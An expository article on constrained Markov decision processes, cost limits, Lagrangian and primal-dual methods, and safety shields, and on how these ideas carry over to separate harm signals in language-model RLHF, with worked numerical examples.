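# Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Safety Shields as Precedents for Separate Safety Signals in Language-Model Alignment

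## Reward, learned reward models and the idea of a separate safety signal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Designers often also care about outcomes that the reward leaves out, or that the agent should not accept in exchange for more reward, such as a robot's collisions or a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon. Research on safe reinforcement learning handles these outcomes separately from the reward. One approach measures harm with a second number, the cost, and keeps it under a limit. The mathematical model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Another approach adds a shield, a component outside the agent that permits only actions from which the agent can still keep a stated safety rule. Developers of language models have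 borrowed both ideas, but their costs and vetoes usually come from networks that learned from human labels, and these networks make mistakes.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its actions. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

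$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The room's physics determines the transitions. A sensible policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off above it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a thermostat that kept the room within that range forever would collect a discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

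This reward does not account for a heater that overheats when it runs for hours. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the heater gets too hot, or record overheating as a second number and treat it differently.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The thermostat's reward fits in one line of code, but nobody can write such a line to score answers to arbitrary questions. Developers of language models instead train a network to predict which answers people prefer and use its output as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the procedure that ChatGPT's developers later reused. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors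 then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

The developers trained a reward model on those comparisons. The usual assumption about how people compare things is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

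$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. It predicts that a response scoring 1 point higher than the other will win 73% of comparisons, and one scoring 2 points higher will win 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over the collected pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. This raises the score of the preferred response relative to the other.

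The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them, and the scale has no natural zero. The InstructGPT developers shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. The lack of a natural zero hardly matters for a reward, since the aim is only to get more of it. But a cost has to be kept under a limit, and that limit means little until someone has decided which score counts as harmless.

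The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The language model is now the policy, and training raises the score of its responses while a penalty holds it near the reference model, here the model as it was after imitating the demonstrations:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

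The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. A response ten times as likely under the new policy as under the reference model contributes a penalty of $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, call the penalty crucial because a model trained to maximize the score without it loses coherence. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026, although RLHF is now one part of a longer "post-training" process that also includes rewards for results a program can check, such as correct answers in mathematics.

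*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the learned score that the policy maximises as a surrogate for the true reward function, and notes the tacit assumption that maximising either one gives the same best policy. The human labels used to learn the score are also imperfect, since the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

### Why a whole response counts as one action

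A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so one could treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this has no benefit in RLHF, because the reward model scores only complete responses. In their experiments, treating the entire response as a single action preserved performance and made training simpler and faster. This turns the task into a bandit problem, in which the prompt is the only state and the episode ends after one action, the response. There is then nothing to discount, and the total cost is the cost of that response. A limit on expected total cost becomes a limit on the average cost per response.

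This simplification fails for models that act over many steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary preference training as a "degenerate" one-step decision process and contrasts it with agents that call tools, see only part of their surroundings and change them. An agent that deletes a file at step 3 changes what is possible at step 30. A score for single responses may also miss harm that builds up over a series of actions that each look innocent.

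### One prompt, two responses

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem that a separate safety signal is meant to solve. A user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while Response B answers fully and in a well-organized way. A labeller would prefer B for helpfulness but A for harmlessness. If labellers can record only one preference, they have to decide which criterion matters more, and the reward model's training data doesn't show that the two conflicted.

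The InstructGPT developers resolved this problem in two opposite ways. They told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". They therefore trained the reward model on a different order of priorities from the one they used to judge the result.

Collecting judgements of helpfulness and harm separately does not help much if they are then pooled. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the criterion behind each comparison "hidden context" because it affects the label but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that a Bradley-Terry score fitted to pooled data ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. The mix of comparisons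 in the dataset therefore sets the trade-off between helpfulness and harm, even if nobody intended it to. If response B is more helpful but response A is less harmful, and 70% of the comparisons concern helpfulness, B beats A 70% of the time and gets the higher score. If only 30% concern helpfulness, A scores higher.

The count also records how often a response wins, but not by how much. Suppose response C discusses what criminologists know about such killers and contains no instructions. The order is B, C, A on helpfulness and A, C, B on harmlessness, with C only slightly behind A. In an even pool, every pair splits fifty-fifty and all three responses get the same score, although most people would call C the best.

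### Three uses for a second signal

Suppose the developers also train a cost model, a network that scores how harmful a response is. They still have to decide how to use that score. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, report that some earlier systems combined the reward and safety scores directly, while others used the safety score as a constraint. The score could also be used as a veto. To compare these options with invented numbers, let the refusal A have reward 1 and cost 0, and the full instructions B have reward 5 and cost 3, ignoring the KL penalty for now.

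The designer can combine the safety cost $c$ with the reward $r$ using a fixed weight $\lambda$, so that the policy maximises $\mathbb{E}[r - \lambda c]$. With $\lambda = 1$, the instructions are worth 2 and the refusal 1, so the policy always gives the instructions. With $\lambda = 2$, it always refuses. The switch comes at $\lambda = 4/3$. Because one weight applies to every kind of prompt, the designer has to guess which side of each such threshold it should fall on. Whatever weight the designer chooses, a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty for harm.

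The designer can limit the expected cost, so that the policy maximises $\mathbb{E}[r]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[c] \le d$. With a limit of $d = 0.3$, the best policy gives the instructions to one user in ten and refuses the rest, for an average cost of 0.3 and an average reward of 1.4. The designer chooses a tolerable level of harm, and training has to find the weight that achieves it. Dai and colleagues first aimed to keep every response within the limit, but switched to limiting the expectation because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to ensure safety for every possible response.

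A separate safety signal can act as a veto. A filter rejects any response with a cost above, say, 1, so nobody gets the instructions, however high their reward. The filter can also be applied when a policy is used, even if the policy was trained without it. Shields work this way in robotics and games. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that filtering individual actions can make the combined system safe but does not find the policy that earns the most reward within a safety constraint.

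Restoring the KL penalty makes a weighted cost even less like a veto. The best policy under the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}$, a formula that Lambert derives for reward alone. No finite cost penalty can reduce this probability to zero for a response that the reference model could produce. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gave A and B equally often, then at $\lambda = 2$, where the policy always refused without the KL penalty, the trained policy still gives the instructions about 12% of the time.

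### Kinds of guarantee

"The policy satisfies the safety constraint" can mean several things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven formulations from the literature. The table shows the main differences between them and also includes a statistical guarantee that Chittepu and colleagues use for language models.

| Limit | Statement | What it still permits |
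|---|---|---|
| On the average | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big] \le d$ | Single episodes far above $d$ |
| On the chance of harm | $P(\text{any unsafe state}) \le \varepsilon$ | A share $\varepsilon$ of episodes that go wrong, however badly |
| On every case | $P\big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d\big) = 1$, or $P(c_t \le d) = 1$ at every step | Cost up to $d$ each time |
| With stated confidence | $\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}[c] \le d\big) \ge 1 - \delta$, over the draw of the data | A chance $\delta$ of ending up with a policy that breaks the limit on the average |

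*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which a limit on average damage still allows high damage in individual episodes. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If damage may not exceed 5 on average, the best policy is to go left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 on average, but under the second, one episode in six has no damage and about one in six has ten units or more.

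A limit on the probability of harm is another kind of constraint. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so a limit on that number also caps the probability, but not the other way round. For example, if one episode in a hundred enters an unsafe state and stays there for a hundred steps, the probability is 0.01 but the expected number of unsafe steps is 1.

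A stated confidence of 90% means that if the whole procedure were repeated many times on fresh data, it would return a policy with too high an average cost in at most 10% of runs. It is easy to misread this as a claim that 90% of responses are harmless.

All these statements apply to a particular policy, and it matters which one. In planetary exploration or medical treatment, which Wachi and colleagues mention, the agent can do damage while it learns, so every policy it uses during training has to be safe. Mestres and colleagues observe that the common methods for constrained reinforcement learning generally do not guarantee this. These methods may go through many unsafe policies before they reach a safe one. That is often tolerable when training a chatbot, because its harmful drafts go only to a scoring network, but less so for an agent that practises with real tools.

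The remaining distinction concerns what $c$ stands for. CMDP theory takes the cost function as given, so a policy with low expected cost is safe by definition. In language-model work, $c$ is the output of a cost model, which only estimates the harm that designers care about. Chittepu and colleagues' theorem bounds the average score that their learned cost model assigns, assuming that users' prompts after release resemble those in the data. The proof does not refer to true harm, so it remains valid even if the cost model passes a harmful response as safe (a false acceptance).

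## What a separate cost function adds to a decision problem

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with one or more cost functions and a limit on each. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Given a reward $r$, costs $c_1, \dots, c_n$, limits $d_1, \dots, d_n$ and a probability distribution $\mu$ over starting states, the problem is

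$$\max_\pi \; V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n, \qquad V_f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu, \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Some authors write the constraints as extra rewards that must reach a minimum. This is the same problem, because a cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

A policy may act at random and may use the full history. In an ordinary Markov decision process neither ability helps, because there is always a policy that takes a fixed action in each state and is best from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains that under constraints memory still doesn't help, but the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on how likely each starting state is.

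### Occupancy measures

Both facts follow from describing a policy by how often it uses each state and action. The occupancy measure of a policy is

$$\nu_\pi(s, a) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_t \gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The factor $1 - \gamma$ makes these numbers add up to 1, so each is a share of the agent's discounted time. A thermostat with $\nu(\text{cold}, \text{on}) = 0.3$ spends 30% of its discounted time heating a cold room. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these shares, $V_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \nu_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, and each expected cost is a similar sum.

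Not every set of shares is possible. The time an agent spends in a state has to match the time it starts there plus the time it arrives from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a \nu(s, a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s', a'} P(s \mid s', a')\, \nu(s', a') \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. The equations, the costs and the reward are all linear in $\nu$, so a CMDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. The policy given by the solution takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \nu(s,a')$.

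Memory doesn't help, because the same formula turns any policy that uses memory into a memoryless one with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and costs. Altman's book also shows that with $n$ limits, there is an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states.

Some designers may reject even that much randomness, since a system that acts randomly is harder to explain and to hold to account. But ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder to solve. Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. In his proof, an agent travels between $N$ towns on one-way roads and earns 1 each time it leaves home. A deterministic policy that ever comes home does so at regular intervals. Two constraints,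 an upper and a lower limit, can fix the discounted earnings at exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, which corresponds to coming home every $N$ steps. The agent can achieve that only by visiting every town once on each round, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

### A best policy that has to randomise

Szepesvári illustrates the need for randomness with two states, left and right. In the left state the agent can stay, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state it can only stay, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, a kind of credit. The cost limit is 0. Let the discount factor be 0, so that only the first action counts, and let the agent start on the left 80% of the time. If it stays left with probability $p$, then

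$$V_r = 0.8(1-p) + 0.2, \qquad V_c = 0.8(1-p) - 0.2$$

The limit requires the probability of staying, $p$, to be at least 0.75. The reward falls as $p$ rises, so the best policy stays with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4. Of the two deterministic policies, always moving earns 1 but has a cost of 0.6, which exceeds the limit, and always staying is permitted but earns only 0.2.

If the agent started on the left only 60% of the time, the best probability of staying would drop to 1/3. The left state is unchanged, but starting on the right more often leaves more slack in the constraint. Any limit on an average lets low-cost cases offset high-cost ones in this way. The earlier serial-killer example assumed that every user asks for the instructions, which cost 3, so a limit of 0.3 let the policy give them to one user in ten. If only one user in ten asks and the other prompts cost nothing, the policy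 can give the instructions every time someone asks and still meet the limit.

### Why the right weight can give the wrong policy

A designer might hope to replace the limit with a penalty of the right size. The Lagrangian does this with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ (with several limits, one for each):

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

If a policy breaks the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ makes its score $L$ arbitrarily low. If it meets the limit, its lowest possible score is its reward, reached at $\lambda = 0$. The constrained problem is therefore $\max_\pi \min_\lambda L$. Reversing the order gives the dual problem, $\min_\lambda \max_\pi L$. This looks easier, because for a fixed $\lambda$ the inner step is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $r - \lambda c$. The dual value is never below the constrained optimum, and the difference is the duality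 gap.

In the two-state example, moving right from the left state is worth $1 - \lambda$ and staying is worth 0. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best penalised policy always moves and breaks the limit. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it always stays and earns 0.2. At $\lambda = 1$, every policy has the same penalised score, 0.4, so no weight makes the policy that stays with probability 0.75 the only best one. The choice between the refusal and the instructions has the same problem at $\lambda = 4/3$, where giving instructions to one user in ten scores the same as always refusing or always answering.

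Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy". For any fixed $\lambda$, some deterministic policy maximises the penalised reward. If every permitted deterministic policy is worse than the best random one, solving the penalised problem can return a policy that does not solve the original. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well, but only playing uniformly at random cannot be exploited. Similarly, the solution to a CMDP has to be a policy that an opponent could not exploit by changing $\lambda$.

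This may seem to contradict a well-known theorem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the constrained and dual problems have the same value if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof averages the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits. Some policy has this averaged measure, and its reward and cost are the averages of those two policies' rewards and costs. The curve of best reward against limit therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, so it is concave, and a standard result in optimisation then implies that the duality gap is zero.

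The two-state example meets both conditions, since always staying has a cost of −0.2, which is below the limit of 0. For limits $d$ between −0.2 and 0.6, the best attainable reward is $0.4 + d$. The slope of this line, 1, is the extra reward per unit increase in the limit, and it equals the best multiplier. At $\lambda = 1$ the dual value is 0.4, which equals the constrained optimum, so the duality gap is zero, as the theorem requires.

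The theorem and the example are consistent because the theorem equates two values and does not identify a policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the relation exact. Every solution of the constrained problem also maximises the penalised reward at the best multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too, and some of those may break the limit or waste reward. Ties of this kind should be common, because constrained problems often need random policies and penalised ones always have a deterministic solution. (The KL penalty used with language models breaks such ties, since it leaves a single best policy for each $\lambda$.)

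Paternain and colleagues extend their theorem to neural-network policies. If the network can match any policy to within a total difference of $\varepsilon$ in each state, its occupancy measure is off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the duality gap stays small. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is $100\varepsilon$, so long tasks need a more accurate network. The result also concerns the true maximum for each $\lambda$, which training may not reach.

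### Changing the weight while the agent acts

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues study a patrol problem in which a fixed weight is even less informative. An agent patrols two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, with a base between them. In either region it can stay or return to base, and from the base it must go to one of the regions. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step solves this exactly, and the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

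If bonuses replace the two requirements, a step at the base earns 1, a step in the first region earns $\lambda_1$, and a step in the second earns $\lambda_2$. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time in the regions to meet the requirements. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent settles in that region forever. The coin-flipping policy is optimal only when both bonuses equal 1, in which case all policies are equally good.

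Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multipliers after training. The agent first learns a policy $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$ that treats the multiplier as part of the state and maximises the penalised reward for each value of it. When the agent is running, a simple rule updates the multiplier after each block of steps:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{c} - d)\big)$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cost over the block and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier tracks how far the agent has exceeded its cost limit. In the patrol problem, too little time in $R_1$ raises $\lambda_1$ until it passes 1 and overtakes $\lambda_2$. The agent then stays in $R_1$ until it has made up the shortfall. In a simulation with blocks of ten steps, the agent switched between always leaving $R_1$ and always staying there. Neither policy alone solves the problem, but over all the blocks the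 agent spent a third of its time in $R_1$. A larger simulation required the agent to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this method keeps the long-run average cost within the limit with probability 1. They also prove that its expected average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far a single step's cost can be from the limit. They assume that some policy meets the limits with a margin and that each block gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's costs.

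This guarantee covers the agent's whole trajectory and holds only while the updates continue. A developer cannot stop the process and release the current policy, since that policy might always break the limit. The developer could instead pick at random from all the policies used so far, but would have to store every one, because averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their behaviour. The guarantee also allows long periods above the limit if periods below it make up for them. The multiplier responds only to measured cost, so it does not rise when a cost model wrongly rates a harmful action as safe.

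### Uncertain transition probabilities

The zero-gap theorem assumes that the task has fixed transition probabilities. Designers often know these only roughly, and may want a policy that meets its limits under every plausible value. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example in which the gap is then nonzero.

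One can picture their example as a robot that earns 1 for each step at its work site and nothing at its charger. At work it can stay or try to leave for the charger, and an attempt to leave fails with probability $p$, somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. From the charger it always goes back to work. The discount factor is 0.5, and the discounted number of steps at the charger must be at least $\rho$. The designer evaluates the reward and the charging separately, each under its own worst case. The worst case for the reward is $p = 0.25$, because the robot then leaves work more often, and the worst case for the charging is $p = 0.75$.

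Ma and colleagues set $\rho = 1$ in their numerical illustration, which no policy can meet because the most charging any policy can guarantee is 2/9. With $\rho = 1/9$, their formulas show a gap between the return of the best permitted policy and the dual value. That policy tries to leave 47% of the time and earns 1.7, while the dual value is about 1.727, at a multiplier of about 2.45. At that multiplier, never leaving and always trying to leave tie for the best penalised score. The best permitted policy scores 1.7, so maximising the penalised score would not select it.

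The gap comes from the step in the proof that averages occupancy measures. Suppose the robot flips a coin once, before it starts, to decide whether to never leave or always try to leave. This strategy meets the charging requirement exactly and earns 1.727. If $p$ were known, a memoryless policy that randomises at every step could spend the same share of time in each place. But the probability it needs depends on $p$, so no single memoryless policy matches the coin flip in both worst cases. Zhengfei Zhang and colleagues closed the gap in 2024 by redefining the problem so that the agent picks one deterministic policy at random at the start.

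The gap in this example is less than 2% of the reward, and Ma and colleagues note that methods based on multipliers may still find the best policy when there is a gap. The problem is also specific to tasks with several steps. It can affect an agent that uses tools, but not a chatbot that developers judge on single responses, because the chatbot has no transitions to be uncertain about.

### Can a single reward express a limit?

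The failure of fixed weights bears on a broader dispute over the "reward hypothesis", proposed by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. It holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If he is right, a separate cost is only a convenience, and a well-designed reward could replace it. Whether he is right depends on what it means for a reward to express a goal.

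A designer could require only that the reward make the desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that this is easy for any deterministic, memoryless policy. For example, the reward can be 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for every other action. But the designer has to know the solution before writing the reward. This approach also fails for policies that need to randomise, because no reward makes such a policy the only optimal one.

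Skalse and Abate therefore use a stricter test, in which the reward has to rank all policies in the right order. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters. For a cost limit, they rank every policy that meets the limit above every policy that breaks it, then order the first group by reward and the second by how close each policy comes to the limit. They prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if that ranking follows a weighted sum of them, so no single reward can express a cost limit except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit.

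The two-state example shows why. Let $q$ be the probability of moving right from the left state. As $q$ rises from 0 to 0.25, policies get better because they earn more and still meet the limit. Beyond 0.25, they break the limit and get worse as $q$ rises. But whatever rewards the designer assigns to the three possible actions, the expected reward is linear in $q$, so it cannot rise until 0.25 and then fall.

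Skalse and Abate also describe a 2022 result by Shuwa Miura, who defined a task by listing which policies are acceptable. A reward has to make all the acceptable policies optimal and none of the others, while a CMDP only has to let the acceptable ones meet its limits. Miura proved that CMDPs can express strictly more tasks of this kind than rewards can. In the two-state example, a single reward could make every policy with $q \le 0.25$ optimal only by making all policies equally good.

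### Which premise of the reward hypothesis fails

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what must be true of goals for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. A goal ranks policies by the histories they produce, and a reward expresses the goal if it ranks them in the same order. Allowing the discount to vary from step to step, they prove that such a reward exists exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms, four from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility and a fifth about time.

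A cost limit fits this definition of a goal because expected reward and cost depend only on the distribution of histories. Completeness, the axiom that any two options can be compared, holds once the designer has ranked the policies that break the limit, as Skalse and Abate do. Their ranking is also transitive.

A CMDP can violate the independence axiom, which requires that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability and Z otherwise to the same gamble with Y in place of X. Bowling and colleagues give one example, and the choice between the refusal and the instructions is another. Under a cost limit of 0.3, always refusing is better than always giving the instructions, which has a cost of 3. The preference reverses when each option is mixed with a 90% chance of refusing. The first mixture still always refuses, with a reward of 1. The second gives the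 instructions to one user in ten, so it meets the limit with an average cost of 0.3 and has a higher average reward of 1.4.

The continuity axiom fails too. It requires that if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Let X be the policy that gives instructions to one user in ten, Y the policy that always refuses, and Z the policy that always gives instructions. X is already at the limit, so a mixture with any chance of Z exceeds it and is worse than Y. A mixture with no chance of Z is just X, which is better than Y, so no mixture is exactly as good as Y.

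The remaining axiom, temporal indifference, requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount. Cost limits satisfy this if reward and cost share a discount, because the two gambles the axiom compares then have the same expected reward and expected cost.

These results do not conflict. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward cannot express cost limits, and the axioms of Bowling and colleagues explain why. Researchers still dispute whether a preference that violates independence is a reasonable goal. There is a good case that it isn't. If giving one user instructions for murder is wrong, it should not become acceptable because the system refused nine others. On this view, the limit stands in for a judgement about how bad the harm is, and a designer who could state that judgement precisely would not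 need the limit. Designers often can't, and Paternain and colleagues argue that a limit is often much simpler to specify than a weight, because the weight that produces a given level of cost depends on the task in a way that is hard to predict. Some limits are also real budgets, such as a battery's charge, where how much an agent can use in one place does depend on how much it uses elsewhere.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues make a different objection in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), a response to the claim by David Silver, Sutton and others that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. According to Skalse and Abate, the paper argues qualitatively, and from biological evidence, that several rewards are a better foundation for general intelligence, partly for reasons of safety. The five axioms do not settle which design is safer, because they only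 determine which goals a reward can express.

### Limits and strict priorities

A cost limit puts safety first only until a policy meets the limit, then ranks the policies that meet it by reward alone. A rule that safety always comes first corresponds instead to a lexicographic order, which ranks policies by cost and considers reward only when two costs are exactly equal.

A lexicographic order and a cost limit can lead to very different behaviour. In the two-state example, the lexicographic order selects the policy that always stays left, which earns 0.2, while the limit allows a reward of 0.4. For a chatbot, suppose that a helpful answer to a medical question has reward 5 and cost 0.02, and a refusal has reward 1 and cost 0. The lexicographic order selects the refusal, and would do so even if the answer's reward were 1,000. This is especially a problem when the cost comes from a learned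 model, because two responses almost never get exactly the same score. Reward would hardly ever affect the choice, and when two responses are equally harmless, tiny errors in the cost model would determine which is chosen.

Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward cannot reproduce a lexicographic ranking either, apart from trivial cases. But the two kinds of goal fail different axioms:

| Axiom | Does a limit on expected cost satisfy it? | Does a strict safety-first order satisfy it? |
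|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes, given a ranking of policies that break the limit | Yes |
| Transitivity | Yes, with the same ranking | Yes |
| Independence | No | Yes |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Temporal indifference | Yes, with a shared discount | Yes, with a shared discount |

A strict order satisfies independence because mixing two policies with the same third option shrinks the difference between their costs but never reverses it. As a result, in a task with finitely many states and actions, optimizing with a large enough fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ on cost finds the best policy under a strict order, even though it does not rank all the others correctly. In the two-state example, any $\lambda$ above 1 works. Under a cost limit, there may be no fixed weight that finds the best policy.

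### Requirements about what could happen

Some safety requirements are hard to write as either a reward or a cost. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". An agent can satisfy this without ever going back, because it only requires that returning remain possible. They prove that for any particular environment there is an ordinary reward that expresses this requirement, but that no single reward does so in every environment. To write that reward, the designer must first work out which states the agent can return from. A cost function also depends only on the state and the action, so the designer must identify the states with no way back before penalizing the agent for entering them.

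## Keeping within the cost limit while learning

A linear programme can find the best policy for a CMDP without trying any actions because it is given the transition probabilities and costs. A learning agent usually starts without them, so it has to learn the effects of its actions by acting, and some of those actions will do harm. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the CMDP framework describes the permitted policies and the best one among them, but not how to reach it safely. A robot that breaks fifty vases while learning still solves the CMDP if its final policy breaks none.

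Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write down the stricter goal. If training produces the policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ in turn, the problem becomes

$$\max \; V_r(\pi_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi_m) \le d \;\text{ for every } m = 0, 1, \dots, k$$

The ordinary CMDP restricts only the last of these policies.

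### Primal-dual training

Primal-dual training adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ and the policy together. A common version, PPO-Lagrangian, builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. In the form that Stooke and colleagues use, each round goes as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records a reward and a cost at every step.
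2. The algorithm averages the total cost per episode and uses this average to update $\lambda$ by the same rule as in the patrol problem, here with step size $K_I$.
3. One network predicts the reward still to come from each state, and another predicts the cost. Comparing these predictions with what happened gives each action a reward advantage $A_r$ and a cost advantage $A_c$, which estimate how much more reward or cost the action leads to than the policy's average choice in that state.
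4. The policy update makes actions with a high combined advantage, $(A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1 + \lambda)$, more likely.
5. Both networks train on the new batch.

A single network could predict the combined quantity $r - \lambda c$, as in some earlier work, but its predictions would go out of date whenever $\lambda$ changed. Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ stops a large $\lambda$ from making the policy updates too big.

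### Why the cost overshoots and oscillates

In the two-state example, the agent moves right from the left state with probability $q$, the limit permits $q$ up to 0.25, and the best multiplier is 1. Suppose training starts at $q = 0$ and $\lambda = 0$ and follows the gradients for both in very small steps of equal size. Without a penalty, moving right increases the reward, so $q$ rises. Once $q$ passes 0.25, $\lambda$ starts to grow, but $q$ keeps rising while $\lambda$ is below 1. By the time $\lambda$ reaches 1, the agent always moves right and its cost is 0.6 above the limit. Then $q$ falls, but $\lambda$ keeps growing until $q$ is back at 0.25. By then $\lambda$ is 1.75, which drives $q$ down to 0.

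Training in this example ends in a cycle in which $q$ swings between 0 and 0.5 and $\lambda$ between 0.75 and 1.25. The average cost over a cycle equals the limit, but the policy exceeds the limit half the time.

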